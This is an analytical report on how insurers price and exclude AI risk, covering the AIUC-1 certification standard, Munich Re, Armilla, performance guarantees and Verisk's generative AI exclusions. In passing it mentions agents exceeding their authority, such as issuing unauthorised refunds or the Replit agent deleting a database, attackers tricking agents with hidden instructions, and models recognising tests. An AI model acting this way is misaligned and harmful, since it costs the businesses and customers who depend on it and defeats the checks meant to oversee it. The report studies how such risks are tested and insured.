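Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules that apply before any harm occurs are likely to change AI companies' behaviour much. They want regulators to start requiring incident reports, audits and tests, and they point to the harm done by waiting. Congress did not pass a law to collect reports of cyber incidents from critical infrastructure companies until 2022, ten years after the Washington roundtable.

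Trout replies that a government agency would struggle with AI too, because nearly all the expertise is in the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties. But unlike an insurer, a regulator can demand reports from every company, including those without insurance, so it could do more about the missing data than about the difficulty of judging a particular system. The two sides have similar views on reporting, and Trout welcomes a 2025 California law that makes large AI companies report their safeguards to the government.

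### Trout's replies

Trout's main answer is that insurers can influence a customer without precise prices by making a safeguard a condition of cover. The underwriter then needs to know that the safeguard is worth having, but not whether it should reduce the premium by 5 or 15 per cent. The underwriter still has to know whether the applicant has it. Travelers would not have insured ICS if it had known that ICS lacked a required safeguard.

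He also argues that even a crude premium that rises with a company's sales gives an AI company some reason to expand more slowly. At cyber insurance prices that reason would be weak, since a company with a $10 million limit would typically pay no more than $50,000 a year. The argument is stronger for catastrophe cover, because insurers would charge a much larger share of the limit.

Discounts would have little effect at these prices either. A 25 per cent discount on a $1 million policy would typically save the customer between $125 and $1,250 a year, and good security costs far more than that.

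Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, also points out that cyber insurers keep their overall loss ratios under control and make a profit. He takes this as a sign that crude measures such as size and sector work well enough to price the business overall. These results are weak evidence that insurers made their customers safer, because an insurer can lower its loss ratio even if its customers suffer just as many attacks. It can charge more, or pay for less of the damage by raising deductibles, lowering limits or adding exclusions.

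Selection can improve an insurer's results too. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, of which 50 use MFA and lose $10,000 a year each, while the other 50 don't and lose $30,000 each. If the insurer starts to require MFA and the second group leaves, the average annual loss per customer falls from $20,000 to $10,000, even though no company has become safer and 50 companies now have no insurance.

An insurer could get stronger evidence by following companies that adopted MFA because the insurer required it, and comparing them with similar companies whose insurers didn't. It could also check past questionnaires against later claims to see which answers predicted attacks. That check would leave out applicants the insurer turned away, since it has no claims from them, and it would need more detailed answers than yes or no. If half the companies that answered "yes" had used MFA only on a firewall,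 MFA would look less useful than it is.

### A large market that covers few of the losses

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham are optimistic about the cyber precedent. They expect AI cover to start small and grow, as cyber insurance did, and they describe cyber insurance as a thriving business worth $16.5 billion in the United States alone. Trout and colleagues give $16 billion for the whole world, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or the two must measure different things. Either way, the size of the market shows that companies will buy cyber insurance, but not whether it has made them more secure.

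According to Trout and colleagues, the cyber insurance market is still small compared with the losses from cyber incidents. Insurance pays for between 1 and 10 per cent of these losses across the economy, and even an insured company recovers only 28 per cent of its losses in the average breach.

Covering such a small share of losses weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent them. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a $1 million breach. At the average rate of cover, the insurer would save $280,000 and its customer $720,000. Cyber insurers also pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. If this insurer passes on half of its claims as well, it keeps only $140,000 of the saving. If promoting the safeguard cost the insurer $200,000, it would be rational not to, even though the safeguard would save five times that amount. Insurers with higher limits and fewer exclusions would have more reason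 to prevent breaches, but they would also take on more of the risk that Schwarcz and Wolff doubt insurers can measure.

### What happens when premiums fall

Insurers can demand the most from their customers just after heavy losses, when cover is scarce. As profits return, more insurers compete for customers. Trout and colleagues warn that this competition weakens underwriters' demands and makes prices swing more when losses rise again. They expect AI insurers to face the same pressure to relax requirements for safeguards such as least privilege, giving an agent access only to the data and tools it needs for its task.

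Reinsurers are well placed to resist this pressure in cyber insurance, since they take half the premiums and could refuse to back policies that don't require minimum controls. But reinsurers also compete with one another, and one that wants to grow may back policies that its rivals refuse.

Some requirements are more likely to survive a soft market than others. A company that has already installed MFA saves little by removing it, even if its insurer stops asking about it. Repeated tests of an AI system, however, cost the company money each time. If the refund agent's maker spends $80,000 a year on an outside audit, an insurer could win its business by dropping the audit requirement, even without lowering the premium.

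## Insurance priced on tests of AI products: AIUC-1, Munich Re and Armilla

Cyber insurers sold cover for years before they began to check their customers' answers, whereas the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) included checks from the start. According to Fortune (2025), it launched in July 2025 with a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and insurance whose price would reflect how safe the agent is. (Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC, wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with co-authors including two of the company's founders.) Munich Re, a large German insurer and reinsurer, and Armilla, a specialist in AI cover, rely on their own assessment of a customer's system.

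### The AIUC-1 standard

The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC attached this release to *Response to Consultation*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
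| Security | 10 | Detect hidden instructions and other attacks on the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Block harmful advice and topics outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs, plan for failures and name who approves changes |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Most of the requirements concern safeguards, policies and records. Six call for tests by a third party at least every three months. The testers attack the agent, try to get harmful or off-topic answers from it, test for any other risks its maker has listed, count its hallucinations, and check whether it misuses its tools.

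AIUC-1's two requirements on society measure risk least well, because they rely mainly on the model developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities. The maker of the refund agent would pass on results from its model provider, and AIUC-1 adds no outside test of its own for these harms, the largest it lists.

A company seeking a certificate chooses which agent to submit and gathers its evidence. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC assesses the safeguards. AIUC tests the agent, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Fin, a company that holds the certificate, says on its page *AIUC-1 Certification* that the process typically takes 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, as long as the quarterly tests continue.

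Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) notes that AIUC has published no procedure for an agent that fails one of those tests. (Mindgard sells testing for AI systems.) An insurer therefore can't tell whether an agent with a valid certificate passed its latest test or failed it and is still under repair.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. A company could certify a version of its agent that only answers questions, then sell retailers a version that also issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly what the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly test results.

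AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to Mindgard, the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large set for voice agents. Frequent revision suits a fast-changing technology, but it makes certificates harder to compare. An agent certified in December 2025 and one certified in February 2026 met different requirements, so an insurer comparing their claims needs to know which version each one passed.

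### From requirement to evidence: hallucinations

Under requirement D001, a company must "implement safeguards or technical controls to prevent hallucinated outputs". AIUC says the company should check facts or flag doubtful answers, and should have the agent cite sources for factual claims. The company may also choose to show users how confident the agent is.

The main safeguard for the refund agent could be a program that checks each answer against the shop's written refund policy before the customer sees it. The maker would show the auditor that program. Prediction Guard, which sells such checks, quotes the evidence for this part of D001 as "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". That proves the check exists, but the auditor can't tell from the code how many invented policies it misses.

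The measurement comes under a separate requirement, D002, which calls for outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months. According to the copy of the requirement in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, the expected evidence is a report from the testers, which must set out the risks they tested, their method and their findings, and track repairs against a timetable.

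Neither requirement sets a pass mark. Suppose the testers ask the refund agent 1,000 questions and it invents a policy in three answers, while a rival agent does so in 30. The published text doesn't rule out a certificate for either company, as long as each has the safeguards, report and repair plan. AIUC reviews the results before it issues a certificate and may apply unpublished limits. But if both companies were certified, an underwriter who saw only the certificates would not know that one agent fails ten times as often as the other.

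A single limit on error rates for every agent would be hard to defend, because a rate that a shop can tolerate in its agent may be far too high for one that gives tax advice. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that each institution should decide for itself whether an agent's remaining risk is acceptable. Its example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The maker shows the limits on the agent's payment tools and the records of its actions, and testers try to make it exceed its authority. Their report states the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and the result of a retest.

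AIUC could adopt that idea by requiring each company to set its own limit before the test, then printing the limit and the result on the certificate. A shop could then refuse an agent whose maker had set a limit of 30 errors per 1,000. The standard currently gives only one figure for test performance, a 10 per cent shift in evaluation results, as an example of when a change to the agent needs approval.

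The accountability requirements also affect what an insurer can learn after a loss, because companies must log the agent's inputs and outputs. Logging its written reasoning is optional under AIUC-1. AIUC argues that inputs and outputs are better evidence, since the written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its answer. Relying on them is sensible for claims, where an adjuster mostly needs to know what the agent did, but riskier for evaluations, where testers look in the reasoning for signs that a model has recognised a test.

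### Requirements for coding agents

Two requirements in the July 2026 release deal with agents that write software. Under requirement A008, which covers passwords and other secrets, a company should scan what users paste into the agent, keep secrets out of the code the agent writes, and securely store any login details it needs.

Requirement B010 concerns the safety of the code itself. The agent should use tested methods for logins and database queries, and its maker should check that any software package the agent recommends exists. Coding agents sometimes invent package names, and a criminal can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it.

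Neither requirement has its own quarterly test. An insurer would want to know how often the agent writes code with a serious flaw, but an outside tester would measure that only if the maker had listed insecure code among its agent's risks. The requirements also would not have prevented the Replit agent from deleting a database. Other parts of the standard address that danger more directly, by limiting which tools an agent can use and requiring outside tests of whether it exceeds its authority.

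### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices and runs a platform where businesses have built more than three million voice agents. On 11 February 2026 it became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The policy can cover the actions of agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, lists the covered losses as data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations.

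The two companies disclosed little else about the terms. AIUC credits "leading insurers" in its press release without naming them, and ElevenLabs gives no insurer, limit or premium in its announcement. Mindgard reports that Beazley, an insurer with a large cyber business, has been named as one of AIUC's partners, but does not connect it with this policy. Without the limit, it is hard to judge how confident the insurers were. A limit of $1 million would be a cautious experiment for so large a platform, while $50 million would suggest real trust in the tests.

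ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. It says the tests confirmed its agents were robust, but it doesn't say how many tests they failed. Even if the agents had passed all 417 tests in a category, their true failure rate could still be about 0.7 per cent, and that figure would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. An insurer could learn little from it about how often an ordinary caller gets a wrong answer.

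ElevenLabs also helped to develop the standard. Mindgard lists it among the companies that gave technical advice, along with Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. AIUC added the voice requirements in January 2026 and announced ElevenLabs' policy in February. As a voice company, ElevenLabs knows a great deal about how voice agents fail, so its advice was probably useful, but it also had a reason to favour requirements that it could already meet.

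ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform start up to 75 per cent of the way to certification, and that one customer certified an agent for property inquiries in four weeks. Certification is cheaper because each customer can rely on safeguards that AIUC has already tested, but this leaves many certified agents dependent on the same safeguards. Many may also share the same underlying models, since Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the models for over 80 per cent of AI deployments. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If its tests miss a fault in the ElevenLabs platform, they will probably miss it in every certified agent built there.

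### Whether other standards require a test result

A company that has to prove its AI is safe can choose from several better-known frameworks. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. STAR for AI is a programme of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that keeps a public registry of companies' security assessments.

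| Framework | What an outsider certifies | Does it require a test of the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards of a particular agent | Yes, at least every three months, but with no published pass mark |
| ISO 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | No |
| NIST's framework | Nothing | No, though it recommends measurement |
| STAR for AI | Depends on the registry entry | Only if the certificate behind the entry requires one |

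The refund agent's maker could earn an ISO 42001 certificate by naming a manager for AI risk, writing down its procedures and reviewing them every year, even if its agent made twice as many mistakes as a rival's. An underwriter would still be interested in the certificate, because a company with good procedures is more likely to notice a fault and repair it. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both certificates, since ISO 42001 covers the management around an agent and AIUC-1 covers the agent itself.

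An insurer has to check what evidence supports a company's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry, because an entry based only on a questionnaire includes no independent test result. By contrast, the *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a sales-coaching software company, describes AIUC-1 certification, which involves quarterly red teaming.

AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that always requires outside tests of a particular system. None of them sets a score that an insurer could put directly into a pricing formula.

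### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, a security researcher, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could lose both a certification customer and an insurance customer if its test is strict.

The auditors have a similar problem, because the company under audit chooses its auditor. Several firms now offer these audits, including Schellman, the first to be accredited, and the British standards body BSI. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of fast, easy audits have already damaged SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect their customers' data.

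He compares the arrangement with credit ratings. Companies pay agencies such as Moody's to rate the bonds they sell, and investors rely on those ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage-backed securities could choose the agency that seemed most likely to give them a good rating. The agencies collected their fees when the securities were sold, so they had already been paid by the time homeowners stopped paying their mortgages and investors lost money. According to TBPN Digest, Kvist himself has named Moody's ratings as a model for AIUC-1.

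AIUC's founders reply that their position is different because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. How much those losses would hurt AIUC depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It acts as a managing general agent, and a partner such as Beazley issues the policies and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums and may earn a further commission if claims are low.

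An invented example shows how much difference this can make. A managing general agent has 40 careful customers, who each pay a $200,000 premium. Together they cost the insurer $4 million a year in claims. Ten careless companies also apply and would cost it $3 million. The agent earns 20 per cent of all premiums, plus 20 per cent of whatever remains after claims and commission. (The example ignores the insurer's own expenses.)

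| | Without the careless ten | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $8 million | $10 million |
| Claims | $4 million | $7 million |
| Agent's commission on premiums | $1.6 million | $2 million |
| Agent's share of the profit | $480,000 | $200,000 |
| Agent's total income | $2.08 million | $2.2 million |
| Left for the insurer | $1.92 million | $800,000 |

The agent earns $120,000 more by letting in the ten careless companies, while the insurer earns $1.12 million less. The agent loses money from the extra claims, as AIUC's founders say, but gains more from the extra premiums. Any certification fees would add to that gain. If the agent's share of the profit were 30 per cent instead of 20, it would lose $20,000 by admitting these companies. Whether AIUC has a financial reason to be strict therefore depends on its contract with its insurers, and it could answer much of the criticism by publishing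 those terms.

The founders' argument also applies only to customers that buy insurance. A company can get the certificate without buying a policy. If its agent then fails, AIUC may be embarrassed but lose no money on its insurance business.

The insurer behind the policy has a much stronger reason to object to lenient certificates. It can demand the test reports or repeat some of the tests. It can also stop backing AIUC's policies, which would put AIUC's insurance business at risk. Investors in mortgage-backed securities had less leverage, because each held a small part of the market and many knew little about the underlying loans. But liability claims can take years to arrive, and by then AIUC would have collected several years of commission.

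AIUC has acknowledged its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and advised the board not to prescribe any particular certificate. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report on AIUC's claim that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI lies in silent coverage. Some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. Rajiv Dattani, another founder, said that businesses could not adopt AI until someone had measured and managed the risk. He may be right, but AIUC would profit from measuring that risk.

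### Munich Re and Armilla

An insurer that tests a system and then pays the claims itself avoids most of this conflict. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, reportedly with limits of up to $50 million. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Munich Re covers both companies that design AI models and companies that use them. If Munich Re overestimates a model's accuracy, it loses its own money, except on any share of the risk it has passed to others.

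Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance business, told Newsmax that no technical method can fully prevent errors and hallucinations, because AI systems are statistical models. An insurer can still cover a system that is sometimes wrong, as long as it can estimate how often.

Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before insuring it and checks whether the customer's risk management follows international standards. It therefore combines the two kinds of evidence that AIUC-1 and ISO 42001 provide separately. It also refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnosis and mental health, where a mistake can injure or kill someone. A good average test score does little to limit the size of the resulting claim.

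Armilla sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks. Like AIUC, it depends on other companies to pay claims, and its reasons for strict testing depend on its contracts with them. But Armilla does not need a public certificate to sell a policy. If its tests are too lenient, they mainly hurt the insurers backing it, whereas a lenient AIUC-1 certificate can also mislead customers who never deal with an insurer.

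When an insurer tests a model for its own underwriting, outsiders may never learn which test it used or what score it accepted. Munich Re could therefore price AI risks well for years without giving other insurers a standard to follow. AIUC, by contrast, publishes its requirements, so developers can learn what they have to do, rivals can copy the list, and critics can point out that it has no pass mark.

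Some AI cover is an addition to an ordinary policy. Founder Shield, an insurance broker, adds cover for hallucinations and AI malfunctions to professional liability policies. Companies can pay extra to cover physical-world mistakes, such as an AI system ordering far too much stock. Ordinary policies don't always cover AI, however. Phil Dawson of Armilla described a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

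### How a performance guarantee pays

Unlike a liability policy, a performance guarantee pays whenever a system does worse than its maker promised. The maker gives its customer the guarantee, and an insurer agrees to reimburse the maker for what it owes. The customer has to show that the system fell short, but not that its maker was careless.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the maker of the refund agent promises a chain of shops that the agent will grant forbidden refunds in no more than 0.5 per cent of conversations each quarter. The maker will pay the chain $100 for every failure above that level. Before agreeing to back the guarantee, the insurer tests the agent and measures a failure rate of 0.3 per cent.

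In the next quarter the agent handles 250,000 conversations. The model provider has updated its model, and the agent now makes more mistakes. An independent reviewer reads a random sample of 10,000 conversations and finds 80 forbidden refunds, a rate of 0.8 per cent. That is 0.3 percentage points above the promised level, or 750 excess failures across all 250,000 conversations. The maker owes the chain $75,000, and the insurer reimburses the maker, minus any deductible.

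This kind of cover makes evaluations much more useful for pricing. A liability insurer that knows an agent's mistake rate still has to guess how many mistakes will lead to claims. Here the contract fixes the payment for each mistake, so the insurer mainly has to estimate the chance that the rate will rise above 0.5 per cent. If it puts that chance at 5 per cent a quarter and expects an average payment of $75,000, its expected loss is $3,750 a quarter, or $15,000 a year. An agent that scored 0.45 per cent in the first test is much closer to the limit. If the insurer put the chance of a breach at 30 per cent a quarter, its expected loss would be $90,000 a year. The maker could therefore reduce its premium substantially by improving its agent.

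The parties must agree in advance on who measures the failures and how. If the reviewer had read only 500 conversations and found four forbidden refunds, the measured rate would still have been 0.8 per cent. But an agent with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would produce four or more failures in such a sample about a quarter of the time, so the insurer would often pay because of bad luck. A larger sample costs more to review but leaves less to dispute.

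A guarantee based on an average can also fail to cover an expensive failure. Suppose an attacker tricks the agent into paying 400 refunds of $500 each, but the agent otherwise fails at its usual rate of 0.3 per cent. The chain loses $200,000. Those 400 conversations raise the quarter's failure rate only to 0.46 per cent, so the guarantee pays nothing. The chain would need liability or crime cover for that loss.

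### Evidence on premiums and losses

Mark Neely, a consultant, argues in *AIUC $40m* (2026) that insurers can discipline the use of AI faster than any framework document can. "The premium becomes the audit," he writes. To show that premiums work this way, an insurer would have to publish how much a better test result lowers them.

Neither ElevenLabs nor AIUC published such a figure when they announced their policy. Fortune reported that AIUC intends to base its prices on safety, but did not report a discount for any particular score. According to Newsmax, testing affects whether a company gets cover from Armilla, but the article doesn't include how much it changes the price. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use evaluation scores in place of claims data, but their recommendation doesn't show what insurers charge.

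None of these sources compares the losses of certified agents with those of uncertified ones either. AIUC could hardly have enough data yet, since its first policy dates from February 2026. Suppose 2 per cent of uncertified companies make a claim each year and certification cuts that to 1 per cent. A researcher would have to observe about 2,300 companies in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Even then, the certified companies might have made fewer claims because they were already more careful.

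The market may take some time to supply those numbers. The Deloitte Center for Financial Services, cited by Newsmax, projects that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion worldwide by 2032. That is less than a third of the $16 billion that Trout and colleagues give for cyber insurance today. Von Gablenz thinks AI insurance could eventually become a larger market than cyber insurance.

Near misses could provide evidence sooner. AIUC has proposed that financial institutions record them in a common format, along with the safeguard that prevented the loss. For example, the refund agent might attempt a $5,000 refund, which its $500 cap would block. If near misses were ten times as common as claims, and certification halved them too, the researcher would need only about 200 companies in each group. But companies without a certificate may keep poorer logs and notice fewer near misses, which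 would make them look safer than they are.

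## Insurers that exclude AI from their policies

Munich Re and Armilla test AI systems because a failure could lead to a claim on their policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to test them, since it won't pay for an AI failure however careful its customer was. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard forms for excluding generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) from general liability policies.

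### Silent coverage

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies without AI in mind. A company can still claim for a loss caused by AI if the loss fits the policy's ordinary terms, which is known as silent coverage. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that a cyber or property policy may cover lost income when an AI logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain.

Companies can't be sure of such cover. The National Law Review warns that a general liability insurer may deny that harm caused by AI was an "occurrence", the policy term for an accident. A professional liability insurer may argue that relying on an AI's output isn't a professional service.

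The insurers have a problem too, because they may owe money for a risk they never charged for. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. CSIS also cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, which found that underwriters collect little data on how their customers use AI. An insurer that provides silent coverage therefore has a financial stake in its customers' AI safety but knows little about it.

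### What the standard forms remove

The standard forms come from the Insurance Services Office, which belongs to the data company Verisk. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces three of the office's new optional exclusions for generative AI. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form that covers products and completed work.

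Suppose a shopper asks the refund agent about a missing parcel, and the agent falsely replies that a named courier stole it. The courier sues the agent's maker for defamation. Another shopper asks whether she can keep using a recalled heater until her refund arrives. The agent says yes, the heater catches fire, and she sues the maker over her burns. Assume the maker's insurance would have covered both claims before the exclusions.

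| Form added to the policy | The courier's defamation claim | The burned shopper's claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Not covered | Not covered |
| CG 40 48 | Not covered | Covered |
| CG 35 08 | No effect, because products cover doesn't include defamation | Not covered under the products policy |

The maker may struggle to find other cover for the burns, because professional liability policies for technology companies usually exclude bodily injury. Insurers expect general liability policies to pay for it.

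All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. Joseph Lam of Verisk told The Insurer (2025), a trade publication, that the forms cover only generative AI because several insurers thought it posed unique risks. But the word "responses" might also cover other kinds of AI. For example, an insurer could argue that a fraud detector that has learned from data creates a response when it returns a risk score for a payment.

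Courts have little to guide them on how Verisk's exclusions define generative AI. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, Verisk based its wording on definitions from government sources and the national body of state insurance regulators. The news outlet The Insurer looked for an earlier definition that closely resembled Verisk's and found none.

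The phrase "arising out of" could matter just as much. American courts often read it as requiring only a loose causal link, although they also tend to read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguities in the policyholder's favour. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI for a single estimate or design decision. If it contributes to an accident, the builder may have no cover, even though people did the rest of the job.

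Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley proposed one that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation might be enough to end the cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Berkley designed it for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies, and that it extends to claims about a company's AI policies and procedures. A director who signed a statement about the company's AI testing would probably have no cover if shareholders sued over it, which gives directors a reason to sign as few such statements as possible.

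None of these exclusions depends on how well a system works. CG 40 47 removes cover for the refund agent whether it fails in three of 1,000 conversations or in 30.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

The published figures on AI exclusions measure different things:

- **Insurers:** More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS.
- **Approvals:** The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, as CSIS relates.
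- **Filing records:** Rosanes reports a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

A single insurance group could account for 750 of these records if it filed three forms for each of five subsidiaries in all 50 jurisdictions. The count also leaves out surplus lines insurers, which generally don't have to file their forms, so it may understate how common the exclusions are.

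A second approval figure looks much lower. Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41 per cent of the exclusions and refused less than 1 per cent, according to a summary in Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026). If the rest were still awaiting a decision, regulators had approved about 98 per cent of those they had decided. Their reasons for refusal included overly broad wording and a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI.

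An insurer that files an AI exclusion may never add it to a policy. Big “I” calls such exclusions a "back-pocket tool". Insurers may file them early because approval takes time, then use them only for high-risk customers. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, has said it has no current plans to use the AI exclusion it filed.

Some insurers appear to have begun using the forms. The insurance broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that CG 40 47 is starting to appear on general liability policies. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI, and advises companies to negotiate over such clauses. Neither gives a count, and in July 2026 Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

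A company that renewed in December 2025 may not see the new form until December 2026. After that, comparing a sample of policies before and after renewal should show more reliably how many have gained an AI exclusion. The sample should include umbrella and excess policies, which add cover above the limits of ordinary ones, because insurers filed about 40 per cent of the generative AI exclusions for these policies. A company with $1 million of ordinary liability cover and a $10 million umbrella policy could lose the umbrella cover for generative AI claims while keeping the ordinary cover.

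### Cyber policies that name AI

Other insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their policies. AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policies for companies that develop their own generative AI, according to the Geneva Association (2025), an international think tank for the insurance industry. The addition covers losses from tampering with a model's training data, from the company negligently failing to get permission to use material, and from liability under the European Union's AI Act. CSIS reports that CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

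Affirmative coverage of this kind makes clear that a policy applies to AI, but it can still pay very little. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the research summary of the Geneva Association's report, found that such additions typically come with conditions or sub-limits. A sub-limit is a lower maximum for one kind of loss. If the refund company had a $5 million policy with a $250,000 sub-limit for AI, it would recover at most $250,000 of a $1.1 million claim.

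A low sub-limit also gives the insurer less reason to want testing. If the chance of a claim that uses up the whole sub-limit is one in fifty a year, the insurer's expected loss is $5,000 a year, so even a test that prevented every claim would be worth only that much to it.

### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often use nine criteria to judge whether they can cover a new risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published the criteria in 1982, and the Geneva Association applied them to generative AI.

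| Criterion | What an insurer wants | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | One fault can disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss | Moderate claims | Misinformation or a regulator's fine can be very expensive |
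| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Data are scarce now |
| Information asymmetry | A buyer who knows little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check how a business manages its AI |
| Adequate premiums | Prices that cover costs and that buyers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small businesses most |
| Acceptable limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
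| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Cover that the law allows | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the main obstacles to insuring AI risks. CSIS gives two different counts of the results, one of which lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The Geneva Association expects losses to become frequent enough for insurance in the medium term, but it stresses that its ratings are subjective and that others may reasonably disagree with them.

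CSIS illustrates the problem of average loss with sums ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed after its chatbot invented a policy to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Such a wide range need not stop insurers from covering AI, since they already cover both scorched carpets and burned-out refineries, partly by setting policy limits.

Policy limits protect insurers less when one fault affects many customers. If 1,000 businesses each have a $5 million policy and all use the same model, a fault in that model could cost their insurers $5 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

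Attestations most directly address the information asymmetry between insurers and their customers. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers could require model audits, outside certificates and regular reports as policy terms. In the same report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine points out that an insurer can often judge a company's cybersecurity from public data, but AI systems mostly operate inside the company. AI insurers therefore depend more on what their customers disclose.

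CSIS argues that every other failure on Berliner's list becomes easier to fix once insurers can verify what their customers do. That is plausible for average loss, since an insurer can better estimate the cost of a mistake if it knows the refund agent can't pay out more than $500 at a time. Accumulation is harder to fix, because a thousand careful companies can still suffer losses from the same faulty model. If each company names its model in its application, the insurer can at least count how many depend on each one and stop selling cover when the total gets too high.

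Insurers also point to a surge in lawsuits. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study in which AI-related cases rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but the percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23 per cent of the cases, and general liability policies usually exclude patent claims and cover copyright claims only in advertising. The surge is therefore weak evidence that insurers need to remove coverage for injuries and property damage from those policies, and fear of accumulation better explains why they do.

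### Whether exclusions make companies safer

CSIS describes the exclusions as regulation by withdrawal. Fire insurers taught their customers something about preventing fires by requiring sprinklers, but an insurer that excludes AI gives its customers no such guidance on preventing AI failures. It also has no AI claims to learn from, so in five years it will know little more about AI than it does now.

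When insurers exclude AI, they can restore a company's reason to be careful, because an uninsured company bears its own losses and gets the full benefit when testing prevents them. A company that can't pay the damages it would owe has less to gain from testing, and its victims could go uncompensated.

A company also has to know that it has lost its cover. More than 60 per cent of the medium-sized and large companies in the Geneva Association's survey believed their existing insurance covered generative AI. Many were probably right in early 2025, when silent coverage was still common. A company that renews without noticing the exclusion may keep testing its AI as little as an insured company does, while bearing the full loss itself.

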